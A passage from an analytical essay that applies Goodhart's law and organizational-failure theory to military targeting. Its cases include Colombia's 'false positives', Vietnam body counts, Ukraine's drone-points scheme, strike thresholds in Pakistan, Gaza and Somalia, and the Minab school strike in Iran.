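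Their commander, Colonel Hernán Mejía, denied responsibility, but in December 2025 the tribunal sentenced him to 20 years in prison for 72 killings. According to Justice Info's *Colonel Mejía’s conviction and the countdown for transitional justice*, the judges found that he had started and promoted the scheme and controlled the reports and numbers that made it look legal. He said he would appeal.

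Incentives alone don't explain the battalion's killings. Soldiers murdered one of the victims, Carlos Alberto Pumarejo, inside its base in June 2002, before Uribe took office. A year later, paramilitaries guided soldiers to Carlos Arturo Cáceres, an indigenous farmer whom they falsely accused of belonging to the FARC. According to JEP Visible, the tribunal concluded that the La Popa killings would not have happened without both alliances with paramilitary groups and a set of incentives, threats and pressures on subordinates to report more combat deaths.

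In November 2026 the tribunal named ten retired generals as among those most responsible for the killings nationwide. Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026) reports the judges' finding that the murders at first had several local causes, including hostility to supposed guerrilla sympathizers, collusion with paramilitaries and pressure for results. The judges found that between 2005 and 2008 a de facto policy made combat deaths the main indicator of success, and the practice spread across the country. Of the 2,702 murders they established in detail for 2002–2008, about three quarters took place in 2005–2008, and the number peaked at 856 in 2007. The findings assign responsibility but are not convictions. The tribunal called on seven of the generals to admit their part and sent the other three, who had already refused, to its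 prosecutors.

The gap between reported and real combat deaths is clearest on the Caribbean coast, where the tribunal examined a representative sample of 796 combat deaths that 19 units had reported between 2002 and 2008. JEP (2025) found that 604 of them, almost 76%, were unlawful killings, which means that most of the reported guerrillas were murdered civilians.

The national total is still uncertain. In April 2026 the tribunal raised its count from 6,402 victims for 2002–2008 to 7,837 for 1990–2016. Dorado Suaza (2026) explains in *Colombia’s JEP increases number of ‘false positive’ killings to 7,837* that the increase reflects a longer period and additional sources. By November the count was 7,961. CINEP's more conservative data contain 1,513 victims for 1988–2011. Uribe objected to the tribunal's new count because it includes 18 years when he was not president (Panza, 2026, *Expresidente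 Uribe reaccionó a 7.837 falsos positivos y arremetió contra Iván Cepeda*). That is a fair objection to blaming him for the whole total, but the earlier count of 6,402 falls almost entirely within his presidency.

### Optimization or fraud under impunity

Colombia meets most of the tests for personal rewards. Soldiers invented cases, which multiplied while the rewards were in force. Official totals for 2002–2007 implied that more than 50,000 guerrillas had died, been captured or given up their arms, while outside estimates put the guerrillas' strength at around 15,000. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is a cobra effect.

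But the fraud depended on impunity. Alston cited estimates that up to 98.5% of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished. Scrutiny may have reduced the killing in Brigade XI. When General Jorge Salgado took over from Colonel Peña, he investigated the unusually high number of reported kills and dismissed Colonel Borja. Reported killings fell from 181 to 60 a year. Salgado seems to have arrived in late 2007, about a year before the national incentives ended, so a determined commander could apparently reduce the killing despite them. However, he presumably also dropped Peña's quotas, so the decline can't be attributed to scrutiny alone.

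In 2008 the press revealed that soldiers had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, a town near Bogotá. The government then changed Directive 29, removed senior officers and set up a special prosecution unit. False positives fell sharply, but these national remedies started at about the same time, so here too nobody can say which one worked. If the model is right, either ending the rewards or ending the impunity could have stopped most of the deliberate killing. The estimates also imply that better courts would not have reduced the army's real combat kills.

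Many Colombian commanders seem to have wanted a high body count for its own sake, whereas Goodhart's law usually describes a superior who wants the goal and a subordinate who exploits the measure. According to the tribunal's indictment, General Mario Montoya, who led the army from 2006 to 2008, taught that combat deaths were the only indicator of success and used to ask subordinates for "litres of blood". He denies responsibility. A soldier testified that another officer, Torres Escalante, knew about the fake combat kills in his brigade, approved rewards for them and wanted to hear about killings rather than captures. A commander trying to weaken the guerrillas would have valued captures, since a prisoner no longer fights and can provide intelligence.

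The civilian leadership is harder to judge. The defence ministry issued Directive 29, but in January 2007 a later minister, Juan Manuel Santos, removed Mejía from his post, well before the Soacha scandal. Plausibly, the ministry wanted fewer guerrillas and was slow to see what its rewards were producing. The second mechanism in Goodhart's own account, in which authorities overlook manipulation because they want to claim success, better describes the commanders.

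The kill count also differed from the signatures and scores that armies use to find targets, because it measured soldiers' performance. Soldiers chose victims who would raise the count and did not use it to decide who was a guerrilla. Colombia is therefore strong evidence of what happens when an army rewards unverified kills, but it provides little evidence about whether a targeting score gets worse when nobody gains from a longer list.

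### The body count in Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam had no moving front line to measure progress by, so they used other measures, the best known of which was the number of enemy dead. Guernica's *Anything That Moves*, an extract from a book by the journalist Nick Turse, argues that this figure mattered more than anything else. Acemoglu and colleagues quote soldiers from Turse's book who said confirmed kills earned three days of leave at the beach. They also cite an account of officers who set "production quotas" for their units. In a poll of American generals who had commanded in Vietnam, quoted in Wikipedia's *Vietnam War body count controversy*, 61% said the count was often inflated.

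*A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017) draws on the work of the historian Gregory Daddis to dispute part of this picture. The American headquarters in Saigon collected more than 180 metrics and knew that the body count had weaknesses. Its problem was that it had no strategy for deciding which metrics mattered. Artillery and bombing accounted for more of the counted dead than small infantry patrols did, and officers assessed those deaths more conservatively. Askonas concludes that the overall count was probably wrong by no more than 15 or 20%.

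An accurate total would not show that the individual entries were right. Guenter Lewy, cited in Wikipedia's *Vietnam War casualties*, thought the count might include 222,000 civilians. The total and Lewy's estimate could both be roughly correct if the civilians in the count made up for dead fighters whose bodies the Americans never found.

Askonas does regard the body count in the field as a case of Goodhart's law, because the officers who reported it were also judged by it. They usually held a field command for six or twelve months, too short to build local support for the South Vietnamese government but long enough to raise a kill count. Some went on unnecessary missions or counted the same dead twice. In Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Division under Major General Julian Ewell reported 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen bodies. Ewell was promoted,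 although the ratio suggests that many of the dead were unarmed, even if survivors may have carried some weapons away.

There is fairly strong evidence that the body count distorted reports and the choice of missions, but weaker evidence that it led soldiers to kill people they would otherwise have spared. Much of the abuse consisted of labelling dead civilians as Viet Cong afterwards, which raised the count but also protected soldiers from blame. This could also happen in an army without kill quotas if nobody investigated civilian deaths. Colombian soldiers, however, went looking for civilians to report as kills, which blame avoidance cannot explain.

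### Points for drone strikes in Ukraine

Ukraine's ePoints scheme also rewards kills, but it requires much better proof. A drone unit earns points when it uploads video of a strike to Delta, the army's battlefield information system. It spends the points on drones and other equipment in a government online shop called Brave1 Market. The head of Brave1, the agency behind the scheme, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "the more you destroy, the more you receive". Units also compete on a public leaderboard.

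The Ukrainian government changes the point values as its priorities change. In spring 2025, a unit received 6 points for killing a soldier, 20 for damaging a tank, 40 for destroying one and up to 50 for a mobile rocket system, according to *Politico* (Euromaidan Press). By August, a tank was worth 8 points and a drone pilot 25, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who runs the scheme, told the BBC that officials can see motivation change when they change the values (*Kill Russian soldiers, win points*).

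If he is right, the points exert real optimization pressure, and units might also pursue high-scoring targets when their sector needs something else. One drone commander denied this in *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’*, saying that competition stops as soon as the Russians launch an offensive and everyone then does whatever best protects Ukrainian lives, regardless of points.

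The scheme has since grown to cover more than 400 units. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency* reports that units can also earn points for reconnaissance, logistics and evacuating people, and in 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced an extension to snipers and more air-defence units. Awarding points for evacuation and logistics should reduce the danger in Neth's model, where effort shifts away from everything the proxy leaves out. But officials must then set a point value for each task, and every wrong value gives units a reason to do too much of one thing.

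Little is known about the scheme's effect on the war. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment* (2026) reports that over 181,000 items were delivered in roughly the first four months of the year, from orders worth 14 billion hryvnias. These figures show that units use the scheme, but not whether it makes them fight better. Comparing them with units outside the scheme would be difficult, because about 95% of drone units have joined.

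In terms of the Colombian model, video lowers α, because a Ukrainian pilot who wanted to fake a kill would need convincing footage, whereas a Colombian soldier needed a body, a gun and a court that didn't look closely. The reward is also less tempting to a dishonest individual, since points buy equipment for the unit rather than cash or leave for its members. Most targets are uniformed soldiers and military vehicles near a front line, so fewer civilians are at risk of being counted as kills.

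Video can show that a drone hit someone without showing whether that person was a civilian, was trying to surrender or was already too badly wounded to fight. The ministry also has an interest in high totals, because it presents the scheme as a success. None of these accounts describes invented kills, but they come mainly from officials and participants. An outside audit of a random sample of the videos, including those that earned the most points, would be a much better test.

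## When leaders loosen or tighten the rules for striking

Civilian deaths can also multiply without any faked kills when someone with authority loosens the strike threshold. That threshold can be a required level of confidence or the number of civilian deaths the army will accept.

### One score, two cut-offs

Suppose an army scores all 100,000 adults in a district, of whom 5,000 are fighters, and flags everyone above a cut-off. A strict cut-off flags 60% of the fighters and 0.5% of the civilians. A loose one flags 90% of the fighters and 5% of the civilians.

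| | Strict cut-off | Loose cut-off | Added by loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters listed | 3,000 | 4,500 | 1,500 |
| Civilians listed | 475 | 4,750 | 4,275 |
| Everyone listed | 3,475 | 9,250 | 5,775 |
| Share who are fighters | 86% | 49% | 26% |

The loose cut-off finds 50% more fighters but produces ten times as many mistaken targets. It adds almost three civilians for every additional fighter. A commander may still prefer it if his superiors will blame him for letting a fighter escape but not for killing a farmer.

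The score is the same in both cases. If the scores of fighters and civilians are both normally distributed with the same spread, both pairs of percentages fit a score on which fighters average about 2.9 standard deviations above civilians. Only the cut-off changes, and it falls from about 2.6 standard deviations above the civilian average to about 1.6. The additional civilians listed by mistake therefore have some of the lowest scores on the list.

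Leaders can also change the other threshold, the number of bystanders a strike is allowed to kill, without changing the list. If the army strikes everyone on the strict list and each strike kills one bystander on average, 3,475 bystanders die, about seven times the number of mistaken targets. Improving the score would not prevent these deaths, because the army already expects them when it decides to strike.

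### The "near certainty" standard in Pakistan

In May 2013 President Barack Obama announced stricter rules for drone strikes outside declared war zones. Officials had to show that the target posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans and that capture was not feasible. They also needed near certainty that they had identified the target and that no civilians would die. Under George W. Bush the standard had been "reasonable certainty", which allowed for some civilian deaths.

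In *Double Standards*, Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021) estimate how the new standard affected civilian deaths in Pakistan. They use a regression discontinuity in time, which fits one line to monthly civilian deaths before a chosen date and another to those after it. The jump between the lines at that date is the estimated effect. Gradual improvements in drones would make the lines slope but should not produce a jump. The casualty figures are midpoints between the lowest and highest estimates from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which compiled news reports and official statements on each strike.

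The study dates the policy to July 2011, almost two years before Obama's speech. Former officials told the researchers that the standard was already coming into force by then, and a statistical search for breaks in the data identified the same months. The study estimates that civilian deaths fell by about 12 a month at that date and that the share of the dead who were combatants rose by about 20 percentage points. A simulation suggests that the policy averted 320 civilian deaths.

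The study's totals also allow a comparison of three periods:

| | Before July 2011 | July 2011 to May 2013 | After the May 2013 speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 263 | 106 | 61 |
| Civilians killed | 607 | 83 | 7 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Other people killed per strike | 6.3 | 5.6 | 5.4 |

Civilian deaths per strike fell by about 95% from the first period to the last, while deaths of suspected militants per strike fell by about 15%. The study also finds no sudden change in the number of strikes or in combatant deaths. A stricter cut-off for who counts as a target should reduce both. If the rules caused the decline in civilian deaths, they probably worked mainly through the limit on those deaths, by making operators wait until a target was away from other people or choose a smaller weapon.

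Whether the rules caused the jump is less certain. The main estimate is only weakly significant. By the study's most cautious method, a jump at least that large would appear about 7% of the time if the policy had no effect. When the researchers widen the window to four years on each side, the estimate shrinks to between 8 and 10 deaths a month, and the 7% rises to 14%. They find no jump when they analyse individual strikes instead of months.

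The choice of date makes these figures look somewhat better than they are. The researchers concede that the true starting date is unknown, and a date chosen partly because the data change sharply there will tend to show a sharp change. Also, in March 2011, shortly before the cut-off, a drone strike on a jirga, a meeting of tribal elders, in Datta Khel killed more than 40 people. The method gives most weight to months close to the cut-off, so this strike may account for part of the estimated jump. Deaths would probably have fallen after such an extreme month under any rules.

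According to Ansari (2022), in *Precise and Popular*, the Datta Khel strike also prompted an internal review that gave the State Department more say over strikes, gave Pakistani leaders advance notice of some strikes, and stopped CIA strikes during visits by Pakistani officials. These are political restrictions too, so they support the view that leaders can reduce civilian deaths by tightening the rules. But they make it harder to attribute any reduction to the near-certainty standard in particular. Hausman and Rapson (2017), in *Regression Discontinuity in Time*, warn that studies of this kind are closer to before-and-after comparisons than to the experiments they imitate. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of changes that happen together.

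Better equipment is the main rival explanation. Ansari, who interviewed 116 residents of Pakistan's tribal areas, writes that the United States brought in more capable drones and hired more analysts and linguists during Obama's first term. Bennett-Jones (2015) adds that drones could stay in the air longer and that their missiles had smaller explosive yields. Raman and colleagues reply that accurate weapons still kill civilians if the rules permit it. That is true, but accuracy seems to have been rising before July 2011. Combatants made up 69% of the dead in an average month before then, yet they use a starting level of 82% to interpret their estimate.

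The policy explanation also fits Yemen less well, because the same written standard had a much less clear effect there. Bennett-Jones reports that at least 54 strikes in Yemen killed 49 to 56 civilians before Obama's speech, or about one per strike, and 23 strikes killed 7 to 24 afterwards, or 0.3 to 1 per strike. He suggests that American intelligence was poorer in Yemen, or that the military command, which controlled more of the strikes there, applied the standard less rigorously than the CIA did in Pakistan. His comparison starts in 2013, though, so it does not test whether an earlier tightening had already helped.

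It is unclear how much of the 2013 policy applied in Pakistan. Zenko argues in *Obama’s Drone Strikes Reforms Don’t Apply to 46 Percent* that the guidance did not cover CIA strikes there and that the agency could still target unknown people. Just Security, a law and policy site, interprets the same reporting more narrowly. It says the exemption removed the requirement of an imminent threat, but the rule on civilian deaths apparently still applied. If so, the CIA could still choose targets by their behaviour but had to avoid killing civilians around them. This would fit the small fall in militant deaths per strike, although some of the unknown people whom reporters counted as militants may have been civilians.

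Near certainty was still a judgment based on proxies. In January 2015 a CIA strike killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto, whose presence the operators had not detected.

Tighter rules may have let some militants escape. Brookings' *Biden can reduce civilian casualties during US drone strikes. Here’s how* reports that a policy analyst whom the researchers interviewed complained of "missed opportunities". The researchers respond in an article for the Modern War Institute that the policy did not expose the United States to terrorist attacks from Pakistan. This is weak evidence that the policy did no harm, because such attacks are rare under any policy. Tighter rules very probably saved civilian lives in Pakistan, but the study does not show how many of the 12 deaths a month they prevented.

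### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The best-known testimony about loosened thresholds comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a target-generation system called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, including low-ranking members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

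Lavender gave people a score from 1 to 100, and the number of suspects depended on where the army set the cut-off. One officer said that when the army defined militants more broadly, the system began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers. Another said that superiors constantly pressed for more targets, and that officers attacked people with lower scores on days when too few met the usual threshold.

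Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army knew Lavender had an error rate of 10%. An error rate applies only to the cut-off at which it was measured. In the invented district, the same score produces a list that is wrong about 14% of the time at the strict cut-off and 51% at the loose one. If officers lowered Lavender's cut-off after the army measured its accuracy, the real error rate was probably higher than 10%.

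Human review could have caught some of these errors, but an officer quoted by Longreads (2024) spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to confirm that it was a man. This check removes women from the list but no male civilians.

The army also changed its limit on civilian deaths, accepting 15 or 20 for each junior Hamas operative, according to the +972 findings that Fortune (2024) summarizes. It tended to bomb these men at home, and some systems often misjudged how many other people were in the building. The Conversation describes a separate program, Where's Daddy?, that alerted the military when a man marked as a target returned home, often to his family.

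These limits on bystander deaths probably mattered more than Lavender's errors. In a hundred strikes on junior suspects, a 10% error rate would produce about ten mistaken targets, while the reported limit would permit 1,500 to 2,000 bystander deaths. The average was presumably much lower than the limit, but even one bystander death per strike would mean ten times as many deaths as the misidentifications. Nearly 15,000 Palestinians died in the first six weeks of the war, most of them women and children, but nobody has published a count of how many died in strikes that began with Lavender.

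The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, identifies buildings and facilities to bomb. Earlier reporting by +972, which The Conversation cites, found that it generated targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". Such systems were explicitly meant to be fast. In a 2021 book, the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 described people as a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. A faster system removes that bottleneck, but an army need not lower its cut-off as a result. It could use the extra capacity to examine each suspect more carefully.

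The Israeli military disputes much of this account. It did not deny that Lavender exists, but it denied using AI to identify terrorists. According to Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a summary of CNN's coverage, the military also said that it reviews targets carefully before strikes and weighs operational and humanitarian considerations when choosing munitions. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot check the cut-offs or casualty limits they described. Still, several officers gave specific and broadly consistent accounts, and the military's general assurances do not address the claim that thresholds changed from day to day.

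### Somalia before and after Maven

In Somalia, a new targeting system arrived soon after leaders had loosened the rules. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme from which the Maven Smart System grew, began using computer vision there in December 2017 to find people and vehicles in drone footage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures below, except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from them.

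| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes and 19 from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but that rise could easily be due to chance. The records are therefore weak evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous to civilians, and they don't support the claim that AI made strikes safer.

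Earlier, in March 2017, President Donald Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that strikes would not harm civilians, according to The Intercept (2020). His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. Any of these changes could produce more strikes, as could Maven, which was meant to find more targets and speed up the process.

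The comparison can't separate the effect of the looser rules from that of Maven. Its "before" period runs from December 2015 to December 2017, which includes about nine months under the looser rules. It therefore measures the rule change poorly too, because the earlier figures already include some of its effect. Dividing the strikes into those before March 2017, those from March to December, and those after December would help. A jump in March with little further change in December would suggest the rules were responsible, while a second jump in December would be consistent with an effect from Maven. Even then, the evidence would be far from conclusive, because commanders may take months to use new powers or software, and al-Shabaab, the armed group the United States was fighting, also changed its operations.

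The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, but Shabibi found one in Syria where the software had a known role. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a survivor, Barakat, who lost an arm, said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was treating it as hostile. The strike shows how a detector can increase civilian harm without misidentifying anything, by giving commanders more chances to apply a loose threshold for striking.

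The early software also made many errors. In her book on Maven, the journalist Katrina Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and at times less than 10%, in new terrain under uncertain conditions. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Palantir, which builds the current system, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. It did not address the Somali figures in the statement that Bot Mutiny quotes.

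Strike totals from later years suggest that presidents influence the number of strikes more than software does. DeCamp (2026), in *US Bombs Somalia for 81st Time This Year*, gives 63 American strikes in 2019, the annual record until 2025, when there were 124. The annual total therefore never exceeded 63 under President Joe Biden, who had imposed temporary limits similar to near certainty and moved targeting decisions back to the White House. Maven was in wider use at the end of his term than at the beginning, so its spread alone does not explain a jump that came when Trump returned to office. However, military conditions in Somalia also changed, and these figures cover strikes, not civilian deaths.

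The number of deaths is much less certain. An archived version of Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American forces had killed 91 to 167 civilians there, while the United States had confirmed five. Airwars depends on local reports, which may be missing from areas that al-Shabaab controls. The gap is likely to become harder to study. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes that year by early December 2026, but had stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025.

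### Political choice or pressure for numbers

Pakistan and Somalia both broadly fit the view that thresholds reflect political choice, since in each case a president decided how much risk to civilians to accept. On this view, Goodhart's law is misleading because the thresholds are a choice, not a technical failure. Officers who approve a strike they expect to kill 15 bystanders have decided how much the bystanders' lives count, rather than lost track of their goal because of a faulty measure.

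But leaders may loosen a threshold because they, too, are trying to raise a number. Suppose the army in the invented district has struck all 3,475 people on its strict list and headquarters still wants names. The analysts have no high scorers left, so they can either refuse or lower the threshold and supply the names of another 5,775 people, three quarters of them civilians. The number of targets has become a proxy for progress in the war, and lowering the threshold is the easiest way to increase that number. This is optimization pressure in the sense of Campbell's law, but it acts on the number of targets and leaves the score itself intact.

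The officer who said thresholds were lower on days without enough targets was describing something very close to this. Counts can also become attractive when nobody agrees on what success is. Blank (2023) notes in *Analyzing the Legality and Effectiveness of U.S. Targeted Killing* that without a clear idea of victory over a terrorist group, analysts may have little to assess beyond the number killed and the group's immediate reactions. Software makes large counts easier to reach. The legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett argue in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) that AI expands the range of people and objects that armies treat as targetable, which produces more targets without necessarily making targeting more accurate. They note that US Central Command claimed to generate 1,000 targets an hour in the war on Iran.

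But the reply covers too many cases if any wish for more strikes counts as optimization. A government that wants to destroy an armed group quickly, and knowingly accepts more civilian deaths to do it, will also ask for more targets, but it is pursuing its actual goal. The optimization explanation requires that people value the count for its own sake or gain from it, and that they lower the threshold to keep the count up even when the additional strikes do little to weaken the enemy.

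The timing of changes in the threshold would help show whether a political decision or pressure for numbers caused them. If the cause was a political decision, the threshold should change when leaders issue an order and then stay the same, however long the target list is. If it was pressure for numbers, the threshold should fall whenever high-scoring targets run low and recover when new intelligence refills the list. An even better test would be possible if headquarters stopped asking for a daily number but left the written threshold alone. If the average score of the people struck then rose, the quota had been lowering the threshold used in practice.

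Armies that use target-generation systems could check this fairly easily, because the software can record each person's score, the cut-off and the time of approval. An investigator would also need to know who set the cut-off, what commanders had asked for that day and whether anyone's promotion depended on the number of targets. Independently checking a sample of targets at each score level would show whether the score itself had become less accurate. For Gaza, the only public evidence is a few officers' recollections. These suggest that commanders deliberately raised the limit on bystander deaths, and that pressure for more targets lowered the score cut-off at least sometimes.

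## Shared responsibility and outdated records: the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles that were almost certainly American destroyed a primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and the American target data apparently still described it as military. That description, a proxy for the building's actual use, was accurate at first and became wrong when the use changed. Nobody seems to have gained anything from the error, so Minab is a good test of explanations that don't involve optimization pressure.

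### How a proxy fails when nobody pursues it

If one building in 200 on a target list is converted to civilian use each year, about 5% of the entries are wrong after ten years without a check. This error grows as the records age, however many targets the army wants, whereas under Goodhart's law it would grow with the pressure on the proxy.

Armies know that records become outdated, and they assign people to check them. Three ideas from the study of organizations help explain why those checks can also fail.

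In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He argued that individual officials are still responsible for their own part, and he objected both to blaming only the person at the top and to blaming the organization as a whole.

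Sharing a task among many people can also weaken checking. Game theorists model this as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that every reviewer wants someone to catch an error, that one check is enough, and that the burden of checking is a tenth of the value each reviewer places on catching the error. If each responds sensibly to what the others are likely to do, two reviewers will each check 90% of the time, and the chance that neither checks is 1%. With five reviewers, each checks only 44% of the time, and the chance that nobody checks rises to 5.6%. For *n* reviewers, a burden *c* and a value *v*, that chance is (*c*/*v*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). Adding reviewers can therefore let more errors through, even though all of them want to prevent errors.

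Scott Snook, a US Army officer, developed the idea of practical drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000) to describe how local practice slowly moves away from written procedure. The book studies an accident over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, when two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters and killed all 26 people on board. The written rules said that fighters had to sweep the no-fly zone before other aircraft entered, but army helicopters had come to enter first on some missions. The helicopter crews also used the wrong identification code inside the zone. These habits caused no trouble from day to day. Practical drift becomes dangerous when units suddenly depend on each other, because each expects the others to follow the written rules even if it has stopped doing so itself.

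The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the idea of the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had found after earlier flights that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Because those shuttles had been lucky enough to return safely, engineers and managers came to classify this warning sign as a normal, acceptable risk.

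Goodhart's law requires something that selects or rewards high values of a proxy, which none of these ideas requires. People whose practice drifts are usually making their own work easier, and people who normalize a warning are drawing the wrong lesson from experience. Both kinds of cause can still operate together. NASA was under pressure to keep to its launch schedule, and an army that demands more targets gives its staff a reason to skip checks they already consider a formality.

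### From naval base to school

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) helps develop targets for the US military. People briefed on a preliminary military inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that the DIA data sent to Central Command, the headquarters running the war, labelled the school a military target. Officers there used the data to create the strike coordinates.

The newspaper's own analysis of satellite images found that a fence went up between the building and the rest of the base between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and the school gained a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. According to Reuters reporting collected by Airwars (2026), a wall already separated the building from the base in mid-2015, and murals were visible from above by 2018. The school also had an entry in a local business listing and a website with photographs of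 its pupils.

The DIA could have corrected its entry, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite images, could have alerted the DIA. But Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. Intelligence officers are supposed to update old DIA data from recent images before using it. A DIA analyst could therefore reasonably think that someone would update an old entry before a strike, while an imagery analyst could wait for a request.

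The database made corrections harder. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. An automated replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office criticized the system in 2020. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

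The Decoder also reports that the images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, after the wall and the murals had appeared. If both dates are right, old images are only part of the explanation, because somebody must also have looked at a building with painted walls and a sports field and kept the military label.

One analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database. An American official, speaking anonymously, gave a similar account in Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), saying that the finding did not spread widely enough among intelligence and military staffs and that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school. The analyst may well have thought that recording the change was the same as reporting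 it. The target developers could take the lack of a correction as a sign that the entry was sound.

A separate no-strike list of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals, offered another chance to catch the mistake. Wes Bryant worked from 2024 in a Pentagon office that was updating this list. He told the Associated Press that people in the Pentagon knew it was out of date, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the office stopped the work. Target developers could assume that any school on the target list would also be on the no-strike list and that someone would spot the conflict. Nobody has established that the office would have reached this school before the war, so it is unclear whether the cuts made the difference.

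### The last checks before the strike

The base was probably a deliberate target, one that planners choose in advance. Former military leaders describe the usual procedure in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Central Command keeps a target list that the United States has built up over decades, and military lawyers review it. The lawyers could have stopped a strike on a school, but they rely on the site's description and would have little reason to object if it described a naval building on a naval base.

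Human reviewers normally look at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can request a detailed software comparison of old and new images. But changes are hard to notice without that comparison. A fence and a few entrances look unremarkable to someone who has never seen the site without them. A reviewer with a long list could also assume that earlier reviewers had settled what the building was. It is unclear whether anyone requested the software comparison for Minab.

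American doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but according to The Decoder it is uncertain whether this review included formal vetting. A letter to Hegseth from Senator Kaine's office (2026) refers to "lists of verified targets". A commander who received such a list could easily assume that others had done the vetting.

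Other accounts suggest that commanders did receive a warning. The platform staff use to develop targets contained alerts about old intelligence, according to CNN reporting relayed by The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Analysts could not update everything before the strikes began. CNN's three sources said that senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the targets. Cohen writes in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

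None of the sources reports what the commanders were thinking. They may have considered the risk small because a naval base rarely moves and most of this compound was military. They may also have been used to such alerts. In Syria in the mid-2010s, American target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Officers who have often struck from old data without a known disaster could come to see its age as routine, which would be an example of what Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance. But if CNN's sources are right, the problem of many hands cannot explain this step, because identifiable people received the warning and had the authority to wait.

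The last possible safeguard was the Maven Smart System. Some Central Command staff had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the underlying intelligence, according to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), in which China's state broadcaster, CCTV, relays American media reports. A spokesperson for Palantir, which builds Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it.

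This account is hard to reconcile with the one about bypassed alerts. If the software flagged old data, the staff's expectation was correct and commanders overruled the result. Otherwise, the alerts must have come from another system, or they flagged an entry's age but not contradictions within it. The staff who trusted Maven may also never have seen the alerts that reached their superiors.

### The strike and the number of dead

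Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning. Teachers in Minab called parents to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. A teacher who survived said the first impact came at about 11:16. At least two missiles hit the school and a neighbouring pharmacy, and others struck the base. Fragments at the site match the Tomahawk cruise missile, and Just Security notes that only the United States is known to have used Tomahawks in this war.

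| Source of the count | Deaths | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April 2026 | 156 | 120 students, 26 teachers, 7 parents, 2 other adults and a six-month-old fetus |
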